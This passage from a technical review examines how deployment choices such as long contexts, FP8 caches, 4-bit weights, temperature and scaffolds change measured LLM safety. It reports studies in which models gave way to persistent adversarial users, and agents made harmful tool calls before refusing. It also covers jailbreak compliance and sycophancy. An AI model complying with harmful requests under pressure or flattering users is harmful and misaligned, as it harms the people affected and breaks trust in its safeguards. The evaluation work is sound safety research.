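For lengths in the tens of thousands, the best evidence comes from tests of commercial and large open models that vary the text and leave the serving setup alone. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, inserted 100 plainly worded AdvBench requests into contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The final question was neutral and only asked the model to synthesise the information it had been given. With no added text, all 15 models were safe on all 100 requests. At 64,000 tokens, six models were still at 100% and the median was 99%, but a few had slipped:

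| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |

With 100 requests, the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash at 64,000 tokens is about 45% to 65%, so its drop is far too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer and generation, lost only 4 points. As with the two Llama models, a result for one model is weak evidence about another in the same family.

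These percentages may make the models look safer than they are. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it fulfilled the harmful request. A model that overlooked the request among 64,000 tokens, or complied badly, would count as safe.

Every model started at 100%, so none could become safer as the context grew. Fu and colleagues also tried attacks that conceal the request, where scores could rise or fall. Under these attacks, longer contexts made OpenAI's two gpt-oss models much less safe, while Qwen3-Next became safer in most versions of the attack.

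### Agents with 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools. They took the tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools and 44 basic harmful tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. The main results below come from tests with random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Advertised maximum | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
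|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly up to 50,000, then jumped near the maximum | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 | Stable up to 10,000, not tested beyond |

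(The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects a discrepancy in the paper, whose abstract gives a final rate of about 10% while its results section describes a fall by half.)

The effect of context length on refusal rates clearly depends on the model. With 44 tasks, a refusal rate near 40% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, but GPT-4.1-nano's rise and Grok's fall are both much larger than that. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, no single correction for length could fit both models.

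However, the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether either model became more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok couldn't complete even harmless tasks, so its drop in refusals didn't lead to completed harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its performance on harmless tasks also halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Without the harmless tasks, a tester would have concluded that Grok had become less safe and GPT-4.1-nano safer, although both had mainly become less able to complete tasks.

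Some models acting as agents began a harmful task, made one or more tool calls and only then refused. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but longer padding increased their share, especially in Grok. A test that records only whether the model eventually refused would miss any harm from the earlier steps.

Hadeliya and colleagues used one model through OpenAI and the other three through OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, so part of the difference between models could come from the hosts' filters.

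### Long conversations

As a chat grows longer, what the user says can affect safety more than the length of the context. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user who kept pressing for harmful help after the model refused. Nearly all answers were safe at the first turn, but only about 45% were by the eleventh. Every model tested became more likely to comply, and the lowest rate, for Gemma 4 26B, was 15%. Eleven turns usually contain less text than the padding experiments used, so length alone is a poor explanation for the decline. The paper notes that the user's later messages may pursue the harmful goal indirectly, and that the model's earlier concessions stay in the context and may influence its next answer.

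*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often an agent that at first refuses a harmful request later carries it out. This happened in at most 10% of the initially refused runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A single-turn refusal test wouldn't capture this difference. Claude Opus 4.6 at first refused in 76% of the adversarial runs and later complied in 8% of those, so it refused throughout in about 70% of all runs. GPT-4o at first refused in 57% and later complied in more than a quarter of those, so it refused throughout in at most about 43%.

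A longer run also gives a model more chances to fail. A model with a constant 5% chance of failing at each turn would fail at least once in 46% of runs with 12 further turns, even if its safeguards never weakened. *BLINDSPOT*'s measure can't distinguish this effect from weakening safeguards. The conversation study can, because it records the share of safe answers at each turn, which would stay level if the risk were constant.

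Harmless conversation may have much less effect. In *Technical Report 145*, the two Llama models received a safety prompt after four harmless turns, in 100 conversations with each cache. According to *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6 — Extended Appendices*, 97% of the 400 final answers were safe. No rate has been published for the same prompts without the earlier turns, so it isn't clear whether those turns raised or lowered safety.

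Using an FP8 cache instead of a 16-bit one made little difference to those final answers. Five of the 1B model's answers flipped from safe to unsafe and one flipped the other way (p = 0.22), while none of the 3B model's flipped. However, the 1B model refused 20% of the harmless fourth turns with the FP8 cache and none with the 16-bit cache. Kadadekar built the conversations from a few templates, including five for steering the topic, so one template that the model consistently refused could account for the 20%.

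### Does rounding error build up in a longer cache?

To produce each token, a model takes a weighted average of the stored values for all the tokens in its context. A longer context adds more rounding errors to that average but doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. If the weights are equal and the errors are independent, the error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of tokens, so four times as much text halves it. But errors biased in the same direction don't cancel, and errors in the stored keys also change the weights. The net effect probably differs between models and can only be determined by measurement.

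The addition can also lose precision, as it did in vLLM. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested whether a model could find a fact hidden in 128,000 tokens of text. It succeeded 91% of the time with a 16-bit cache and 13% with FP8. They traced the loss to Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, whose running totals in FP8 calculations are less precise than the documentation states.

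The three-digit machine from the rounding example shows how this can happen. If it adds 5,000 ones one at a time, it gets stuck at 1,000, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the ones in groups of 100 and then adds the groups, it reaches exactly 5,000. Kübler and colleagues made a similar repair by moving partial sums into a more precise store, and the success rate with FP8 went back up to 89%.

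Cache precision and context length did interact here, but the tests measured the model's ability to find information, not its safety. The fault also depended on the hardware, since the next generation of Nvidia GPUs, Blackwell, doesn't have it. A test on short prompts could easily have missed the fault. These tests don't show whether a model that can't find a fact in its context also loses track of an operator's safety instructions.

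The loss that remained after the repair varied by model. On another long-context test, Llama 3.3 70B kept 97% to 98% of its 16-bit score with contexts up to 128,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5 27B matched its 16-bit score with contexts up to 1 million. Qwen3 30B kept about 94% with contexts up to 256,000, and the gap was clearer at the longest lengths. Kübler and colleagues also tested long answers to short prompts, which fill the cache with the model's own output. On these, FP8 lowered the score of a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B by only 1 or 2 points on average.

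### What a test of length, precision and model would need

For each model and context length, the tester measures Δ, the FP8 cache's effect on the safe rate. The tester then checks whether Δ differs between the shortest and longest contexts, and whether that difference varies between models.

Each longer padding text should contain the shorter one next to the request, so that the words nearest the request stay the same at every length. Testing at least two unrelated texts would show whether the result comes from the length or from one particular novel. At each length, the tester also needs to ask harmless questions that depend on the context, to catch a collapse like Grok's.

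Each prompt and its answer should together fit inside the context window the model was trained on. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) found that a model's text quality degrades severely as the stored context nears or passes that window, which is 8,192 tokens for Llama 3, even if the GPU has memory to spare. Researchers whose sweep crossed this limit could mistake that degradation for an effect of the cache. The batch size also has to stay the same at every length, which on the H100 described earlier means at most seven requests at a time.

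The number of prompts depends on the flip rate. If 3% of pairs flip, and flips at different lengths are unrelated, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in Δ requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.03 / 0.03² ≈ 523

prompts for each model. The 2 is there because the change is a difference between two values of Δ. Take lengths of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, and four models, two sizes from each of two families. Add a second run with the 16-bit cache and the requests reordered, to measure the noise floor. That makes about 18,800 answers and 270 million tokens of prompts, three quarters of them at the longest length. Detecting a 1-point change would take nine times as many prompts, and the harmless questions and second padding text would add to the cost.

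The repeated 16-bit run can also help identify why Δ grows with length, if it does. Long text may bring more prompts close to the line between refusing and answering, which could raise Δ even if the FP8 cache introduced no more error than before. Flips between the two 16-bit runs should then become more common too. If only the FP8 flips increase, the cache's own error is the more likely cause. Measuring the difference in logits between the FP8 and 16-bit caches at the first token of the answer would capture that error directly, including on prompts that the model refuses every time.

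## What do factorial studies of other deployment choices show?

Operators also compress a model's weights, raise its temperature and wrap it in programs that split up its work. Some of these choices shift average safety scores by ten points or more, much further than batching has. The size and direction of the shift usually depend on the model. There is much less evidence that two such choices worsen each other's effects.

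### Weight precision and temperature

Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and three levels of weight precision: the original 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights made with GPTQ, and 4-bit weights made with AWQ. GPTQ and AWQ are compression methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. The researchers ran 161 of the 162 possible combinations and collected about 2,000 answers from each. Six language models judged the answers, and the main outcome was the attack success rate.

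Quantizing to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature changed the average rate only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable. In vulnerable models, decision instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0.

Prasad and Pal calculated a Compound Degradation Index to see whether compression and temperature amplify each other's effects. The index is negative when the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, and it ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. If it is in units of attack success, as seems likely, then at −0.195 a model that loses 10 points to compression alone and 15 to temperature alone would lose only 5.5 to both together. An operator who added up the separate losses would usually overestimate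 the combined loss.

That is good evidence against a general "double penalty", but it doesn't show that the two choices are independent, since −0.195 would be a large interaction in the safe direction. Some of that interaction may come from the scale, because a prompt that already fails after compression can't fail again at a higher temperature. The range also isn't a confidence interval. With 2,000 independent answers per configuration and attack success near 20%, the largest of 90 such comparisons would reach about 4 percentage points by chance, so +0.045 could easily be noise.

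*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found a similar difference between average results and results on individual prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Yet average compliance with harmful requests across the study's four models was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, possibly because the answers had become less coherent. Someone comparing only the averages would judge the least stable setting to be the safest, even though an attacker could resend a prompt at that setting until the model complied.

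### Does a quality check catch lost refusals?

Many operators check only that a compressed model still writes well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether this check can replace safety testing, using 51 combinations of model and weight format. These included six models from four families in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, at precisions down to 2 bits, and eleven 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ versions. Kadadekar ran the same tests of writing quality, refusal, truthfulness and bias on every combination.

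Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all, and calculated the correlation within each model. In every pair, it was positive for some models and negative for others. Pooling the models can hide this or even reverse a relation that holds within all of them, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Precision | Quality | Refusals |
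|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16-bit | 90 | 60% |
| A | 4-bit | 86 | 55% |
| B | 16-bit | 70 | 95% |
| B | 4-bit | 66 | 90% |

Within each model, lower quality goes with fewer refusals, but across all four rows the higher-quality versions refuse less. An operator looking at the pooled correlation would therefore conclude that losing quality makes a model safer. Kadadekar's data are messier than this because the direction of the correlation differs between models, so any pooled direction is wrong for some of them.

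The 36 split pairs are less striking than they sound, because most pairs would split even if quality and safety were unrelated. Each model's correlation would then be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the six models would show both signs 97% of the time. The result therefore undermines quality as a proxy for safety, but it doesn't show that the relation runs in opposite directions in different families.

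The individual failures are more persuasive. Kadadekar calls a combination a "hidden danger" if quality falls by no more than 2 points while refusals fall by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions. The BERTScore in the table measures how closely an answer matches a reference text.

| Model and format | Change in BERTScore, in points | Change in refusals, in points |
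|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, from the same research programme, attributes the quality gains of the compressed Llama 1B in the top row to degenerate, repetitive output that happens to score well. That row therefore doesn't show a good model losing its refusals, and a person reading a few answers might have rejected that version at once. The Llama 3B and Mistral rows are better evidence that a model can lose refusals without a visible drop in quality, since their quality scores barely moved. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a compressed cache, where Mistral lost refusals while its perplexity hardly changed.

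Kadadekar also built a screen from changes in the wording of refusals, such as how often a model opens with its usual phrase. The screen flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and left 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar set its weights and cut-offs on the same data, so an operator would have to recalibrate it. It also needs the model's answers to harmful prompts, so it takes almost as much work as a refusal test.

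### Why studies of 4-bit weights disagree

Prasad and Pal found AWQ mostly harmless, while Kadadekar found large losses with it. A likely reason, given by Kaya (2026) in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, is that the result depends on the exact rounding errors in each compressed copy, or "build" in Kaya's terms.

Kaya compared 16-bit and 4-bit builds of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16-bit and 34.8% in the standard 4-bit build. Compliance fell further, by 16.0 points, in another 4-bit format, MXFP4. The standard 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm. In another test, each model had to continue a compliant answer whose first eight tokens came from a copy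 of that model modified to no longer refuse. Here the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content more often than the 16-bit build, by 6.2 points according to an automated judge and 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

Any disturbance of the weights might have had these effects, so Kaya made artificial errors of the same size. Let *W* be the original weights and *E* the error that rounding adds. Kaya shuffled *E*, replaced it with random noise, reversed its sign, and rescaled it:

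test weights = W + aE, with a = −1, ½, 1 or 2

The shuffled and random errors raised compliance in some builds and lowered it in others, with an average effect close to zero. Scaling the real error changed compliance almost proportionally. Reversing it also reversed the direction of the estimated effects, though neither reversed build alone differed significantly from the original. This is fairly strong evidence that the pattern of the error matters as well as its size. However, all of Llama's shuffled builds became less compliant, so part of Llama's shift under the real error may be a general response to disturbance.

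The name of a compression method is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Kaya's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, but the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of the same model fell by 22.7 points. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Some builds are also broken. Kaya excluded a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5 3B because it had almost lost the ability to predict text, and similar failures may explain some of Kadadekar's largest drops in refusals.

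The two studies agree on Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format. It shifted neither of the models Kaya tested it on, and by the judge's count it changed refusals by at most 2.73 points in Kadadekar's six. That is encouraging for models of up to 7 billion parameters, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after all the safety checks.

Compression can also flip many answers without moving the average. In Kaya's test with the forced opening, 8-bit builds changed the label of 3.0% to 10.1% of answers, with no significant net shift. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. As with batching, uncertain answers are the most likely to flip. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested decision-making rather than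 safety. In one of its tests, the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for all the flips from one 8-bit format and 86% of the flips from a 4-bit one.

### When a scaffold changes the question

A scaffold changes the words the model reads, so it can affect answers far more directly than rounding does. Gringras tested three scaffolds on six models and kept 60,112 answers after exclusions. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In map-reduce, the model splits a task into parts, answers them in separate calls, and combines the results.

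Map-reduce cut the odds of a safe answer by 36% (odds ratio 0.64, 95% interval 0.61 to 0.68) and the safe rate by 7.3 points. ReAct had an odds ratio of 0.96 and the multi-agent scaffold 0.95, and each lowered the safe rate by 0.8 points. Both of those small losses were statistically significant, and both passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. The averages conceal large differences between models:

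| Model | Safe rate when called directly | ReAct, change in points | Multi-agent, change in points | Map-reduce, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

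Gemini's scores leave out the sycophancy test, the hardest of the four, so they aren't comparable with the rest. Among the other five models, Llama 4 comes last when called directly but second under map-reduce, and Opus's lead over the runner-up shrinks from 11.8 points to 1.8. Mistral and GPT-5.2 are within 1.4 points of Llama under map-reduce, so its second place is uncertain, but its 12.8-point lead over DeepSeek is much too large to be chance.

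The effect depended even more on the test set. Map-reduce lowered the score on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points and on the BBQ bias test by about 8, but raised it on a test set that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. On sycophancy, the average score rose by an insignificant 0.4 points because Opus's large loss and Llama 4's large gain nearly cancelled out.

The multi-agent scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose answer is in the accompanying passage, even though it looks harmless on average. It also raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points. An operator whose users mostly ask questions about a supplied passage therefore can't rely on the pooled equivalence result. The instructions inside a scaffold may explain part of the drop. When Gringras told models to check aggressively for bias, BBQ accuracy fell in all six, by 2.3 points in Opus and 22.0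 in Mistral.

### How much of the loss comes from the format?

Three of the four test sets are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually drops the options when it splits up a question. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the original questions contained option markers such as "(A)", but only 8 of the 423 calls that worked on the parts included them. Without the options, the model answered an open question, and a final call had to turn that answer into one of the choices.

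To measure the cost, Gringras put the options back into every call and reran 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions on five models:

| Model | Safe, called directly | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

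Across all five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The missing options explain much of the decline overall, nearly all of it for Opus and none for Llama 4. This estimate is approximate because the new prompts also told the model to consider the options. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the decline, since asking models to reason at length without splitting the task changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points on a similar set of questions.

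Question format also affects scores when no scaffold is used. In a separate experiment on matched questions, models resisted sycophancy 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% when they answered freely. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions and Opus on the free-response ones. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free responses, so some of the 19.6-point gap may come from the difference in scoring.

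An operator who deploys map-reduce on multiple-choice tasks will get these worse answers. But most chatbot users don't supply lettered options, so the 7.3-point loss is a poor estimate of how much less safe a chatbot would become. The four test sets also contain few plainly harmful requests, so the study provides little evidence about whether scaffolds weaken refusals of such requests.

### Speculative decoding at temperature zero

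The guesses in speculative decoding often come from a small draft model, and if it is less safe than the full model, some of its unsafe tokens might get through. Kadadekar tested this in *Technical Report 144* with three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on 468 safety prompts. The tests compared rejection sampling, the standard rule for accepting guesses, with typical acceptance, a looser rule that accepts guesses to which the full model assigns a high enough probability.

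Neither rule measurably changed safety. At most four refusals flipped in any pair, and the pooled odds ratio was 1.000 (95% interval 0.835 to 1.198). The safe rate was the same whether the draft model proposed 1, 3, 5, 8 or 12 tokens ahead. Some of the published flip counts are inconsistent. For example, one pair shows two flips towards compliance and none back, but a change of exactly zero. These discrepancies are too small to affect the result.

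All these runs used a temperature of zero, so the full model should accept a draft model's guess only if it matches its own top choice. The draft model should therefore affect speed but not content. Another run supports this explanation. Kadadekar replaced the Llama draft model with one trained to prefer harmful answers, and all 4,006 outputs were identical to those from the ordinary draft model.

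The null result is therefore convincing, but it was nearly guaranteed, and it doesn't carry over to higher temperatures, where typical acceptance could let the draft model influence which of several plausible tokens the main model produces. The most useful test to run would use the harmful draft model with typical acceptance at a temperature of about 0.7. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter draft model but didn't measure a baseline for the large model alone, so that run can't show whether speculative decoding changed anything.

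Changing the number format had a bigger effect. When Kadadekar switched from another 16-bit format to bf16, with speculation on throughout, the wording changed in 47% to 64% of answers. The safe rate on individual tests moved by up to 2.7 points.

### Which choice should an operator test first?

The table lists these results alongside those for load, cache precision and context length. Its rows cover different outcomes (refusals, harmful compliance and correct answers) and very different models, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

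| Choice | Effect on average safety | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding, temperature 0 | None measurable | Three pairs of small models |
| Batch size | About 0.2 points safer | 15 small models |
| Concurrency, with requests in a queue | At most 0.4 points | Small models |
| FP8 cache (E4M3) | 1.3 points more over-refusal; 6 points fewer refusals of harmful requests | Two small Qwen models; one 7B Qwen |
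| Temperature, 0 to 1.0 | Modest, but decision instability up to 53% | Nine models |
| Map-reduce scaffold | From 15.5 points less safe to 0.9 safer | Six large models |
| 4-bit weights | From 68 points fewer refusals to 16 points less compliance with jailbreaks | Models up to 7B |
| 64,000 tokens of surrounding text | From no change to 45 points less safe | 15 large models |

The concurrency figure comes from Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 137*, which also compared serving programs. It could not show that any two were equivalent within 3 points, so switching programs may or may not matter. The safety scores behind that comparison are not very reliable, since *Conclusive Report 134-137* reports weak agreement (kappa 0.147) between its automated classifiers and language-model judges.

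Explained variance can understate how much a scaffold affects safety. Gringras reports that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of test set explains 15.1%. Because each answer is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation is between questions, a scaffold can make one answer in 14 unsafe and still explain only 0.5% of the variation. The change in points for the worst-affected model is more useful for deciding what to test.

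By that standard, the exact weight file should be tested first, especially if it is a 4-bit build from a third party. The scaffold and the kind of long text the service will handle come next, because both change what the model reads. Temperature follows, and it needs repeated samples of each prompt because the average can hide most of its effect. Cache precision comes after that, but should be tested earlier for a model like Qwen2.5 7B, which refuses less often even with an FP8 cache. Batch size can be tested later, because Kadadekar put the rate of genuine flips in the first batch study at about 0.16%. Speculative decoding can also be tested later if the service runs at temperature zero.

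## When can a configuration be certified without testing it again?

An operator can skip a test if earlier results already cover the new configuration. A certificate records what they cover. It is a stated claim that a safety result holds for a named range of configurations, with its evidence and limits. Each kind of finding permits something different:

| Finding | What the operator may do without a new test | What still needs a test |
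|---|---|---|
| The change stays within the margin across the tested range | Use any configuration in that range | Anything outside it |
| One model family shows an effect that stays about the same across serving conditions | Use the range for the other tested families, and for this one with an exception or a separate limit | Every new family |
| The effect varies with a serving factor | Use the levels that passed, or cap the factor there | Every other level the service will reach |
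| The result is inconclusive | Nothing new | The same comparison, with more prompts |

Suppose an FP8 cache passes at batch sizes up to 32 and fails at 64. The operator can set the server's maximum batch size to 32 and certify that configuration. The cap is easy to enforce, but it can defeat the purpose of switching to FP8. Cloudflare's FP8 cache, for example, made room for more simultaneous requests, and a low cap would give up that gain.

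Xu and colleagues found that two sizes of Qwen2.5 differed greatly in sensitivity, so a certificate should name the models tested, not just their family. A new size from a tested family needs its own test.

Certificates also can't be chained. If configuration B is within 3 points of A, and C is within 3 points of B, then C may be almost 6 points from A. If an operator upgrades monthly and compares each configuration only with the previous month's, the results could drift by up to 15 points in five months without failing a test. Each new configuration therefore has to be compared with the one that had the full safety evaluation.

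### A sample certificate

Kadadekar's larger star study, which compared FP8 and 16-bit caches in six serving states, contains enough data for a modest certificate:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Change covered | From a 16-bit cache to an FP8 cache in the E4M3 format |
| Models | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 3B, Phi-3 mini |
| Software | vLLM 0.19.1 |
| Serving states | Batch size 1, prefix caching off and temperature 0, or that baseline with one change: batch 8, batch 32, prefix caching on, temperature 0.7 or temperature 1.0 |
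| Claim about XSTest | The share of correct responses changes by less than 3 points |
| Claim about harmful prompts | At most about 1% of refusals flip, on prompts like those tested |
| Evidence | About 390 XSTest pairs and 299 harmful-prompt pairs for each model in each state |
| Exception | Qwen2.5 1.5B has the harmful-prompt claim only |
| Exclusions | Two or more changes from the baseline at once, speculative decoding, long contexts, other models, other cache formats, deliberate attacks |

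Qwen2.5 1.5B is the exception because three of its six XSTest results were inconclusive. Leaving it out after seeing those results makes the other four models look slightly better than they should, and a fresh run on those four would correct this. People would also need to read a sample of the answers to harmful prompts before anyone issued the certificate, because the reported agreement between the judges is hard to reconcile with a perfect refusal score.

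An operator who runs Llama 3.2 3B at batch 32, with everything else at the baseline, could switch to the FP8 cache under this certificate. If prefix caching were also on and the temperature were 1.0, the operator would first have to run about 750 prompts with each cache, or 1,500 answers in all, which takes little compute for a small model.

Banterhearts issued a much broader certificate from the same data. It covers instruction-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion parameters in the three families, with any combination of the tested batch sizes, caching settings and temperatures. The whitepaper gives the example of Qwen2.5 1.5B at batch 8, with prefix caching on and a temperature of 0.7. It approves the FP8 cache for this configuration because each setting appears somewhere in the tested range.

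No one tested that combination, and the XSTest result for this model at temperature 0.7 alone was inconclusive. Banterhearts attaches a warning to monitor over-refusal, which is sensible for a fault that mostly annoys users, but under the rules above the example configuration would need to be tested before it could be certified.

### Test the exact stack, or trust a range?

The same research programme published two different recommendations three days apart. In the batch paper of 25 May 2026, Kadadekar recommends "exact-stack validation", in which the operator tests refusals at the batch setting and with the kernels that the service will use. The test should include ordinary questions as a control and at least one check that requests really ran in a batch. The whitepaper of 28 May instead tells operators to rely on a single FP8 certificate within the tested range, supported by a protocol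 of five layers:

| Layer | Question | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judges | Can an operator trust one judge's labels? | No, agreement was just too low (κ = 0.69), so at least three judges vote |
| 2. Screens | Is the wording of refusals stable, and does speculative decoding leave answers alone? | Passed, for speculative decoding only at temperature zero |
| 3. Software | Do measurements survive a change of software version? | Failed, for measurements of speed |
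| 4. Scale | Does the result hold from 7 to 72 billion parameters? | Not run |
| 5. Serving conditions | Is the effect of FP8 the same across batch sizes, caching settings and temperatures? | Passed, by the programme's own criterion |

Banterhearts states that a claim is supported only when every layer below it has passed, but its certificate rests on layer 5, and layer 4 never ran. The whitepaper instead treats layer 4 as a limit on scope and restricts the certificate to small models. In layer 3, a new minor version of Triton, a compiler for GPU code, cut one optimization's speed gain from 62.82% to 0.84% on the same GPU. Banterhearts counts this against claims about speed and not against the safety result, which is fair for the version tested but doesn't show that the safety result would hold after an upgrade.

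The best argument for testing the exact stack is that flips depend on details nobody can predict from a specification, as Kadadekar's move from a laptop GPU to an H100 showed. Testing the exact stack also catches ordinary faults, such as a misconfigured server, that a certificate based on someone else's hardware could not reveal.

One reason to certify ranges is that a live service has no single exact stack, because its batch size can change at every step. Running 750 prompts with each of the two caches in all 18 combinations that the whitepaper covers would take 27,000 answers for each model, compared with 9,000 for the six states of the star. Testing each combination separately also makes false alarms more likely.

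The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different comparisons. The FP8 certificate is based on comparing two caches at the same batch size, while the batch paper compares two batch sizes with the same cache. Suppose refusals fall from 90% at batch 1 to 85% at batch 32 with either cache. FP8 has no effect at either size, so the certificate holds, but a test at batch 1 overstates the refusal rate of a service running at batch 32 by 5 points. An operator with an FP8 certificate therefore still needs to test batch size.

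The whitepaper would let an operator turn on FP8 in an untested combination of tested settings, but the batch paper would require a test first. The batch paper's position is better because one test takes little effort. A reasonable compromise is to use the range certificate for the states that ran and add one exact-stack test at the service's busiest common configuration.

### Three grounds for skipping a test

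The strongest ground for certifying a configuration without retesting it is that the output can't change. With batch-invariant kernels, a refusal recorded at batch size 1 also holds at batch size 32. This invariance extends to untested prompts because it follows from how the kernels work rather than from a sample. Rane's 3,380 identical answers serve mainly as a check that the software works as designed.

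However, the service has to run the same kernels as the test, and a change of precision still requires a new test. The kernels also reproduce any harmful answer found in the test every time the service receives the same prompt.

A statistical equivalence test can certify a change that alters the arithmetic, such as an FP8 cache, but only for the average score and only on prompts like those tested. Whether the change passes can also depend on which kernels the test uses. With default kernels, the FP8 cache in Rane's study changed accuracy by +0.13 points, with a 90% interval from −0.37 to +0.63, and passed a one-point equivalence test. With batch-invariant kernels and the same model, questions and cache format, the change was −0.47 points, with an interval from −1.02 to +0.11, which is inconclusive.

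A quick screen is the weakest basis for certifying a configuration without retesting it. It predicts which models or prompts are likely to flip, as the share of reworded answers did in the batch studies, but doesn't measure whether refusals change. Rane tried predicting flips from the margin by which each chosen token beat the runner-up. When comparing a question that flipped under an exact change with one that didn't, this measure ranked the flipping question as more fragile 89% of the time. The 10% of questions with the narrowest margins contained 70% of the flips, so an operator who retested only those would miss the other 30%. Answer length predicted flips almost as well (88%), and the margin was less accurate for flips caused by FP8 (78%).

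Screens based on the model's internals have done worse. Banterhearts reports that four internal measures, including the model's uncertainty about its first token, had almost no correlation with which 4-bit models became dangerous (all below 0.15). Some of the most dangerous versions were also the most confident, so they would have passed a screen based on confidence.

Operators can therefore use a screen to decide what to test first, and a warning is a good reason to test. A clean result doesn't justify skipping the test unless the two configurations give exactly the same text for a prompt. In that case the prompt's label can't differ, so the operator needs to judge only the prompts whose text changed. In Rane's study, comparing texts first would have avoided about three-quarters of the grading after a restart and nearly half after a switch to an FP8 cache.

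### Between the tested levels, and beyond them

An operator who has tested batch sizes of 8 and 32 will probably also run at 16. If the effect changes gradually, its value at 16 lies between the two measured values, so if both pass, 16 does too. There is no similar limit at 128, because larger batches or longer contexts can introduce causes that were absent from the tested range, such as the loss of precision that Kübler and colleagues found in FP8 calculations over very long texts.

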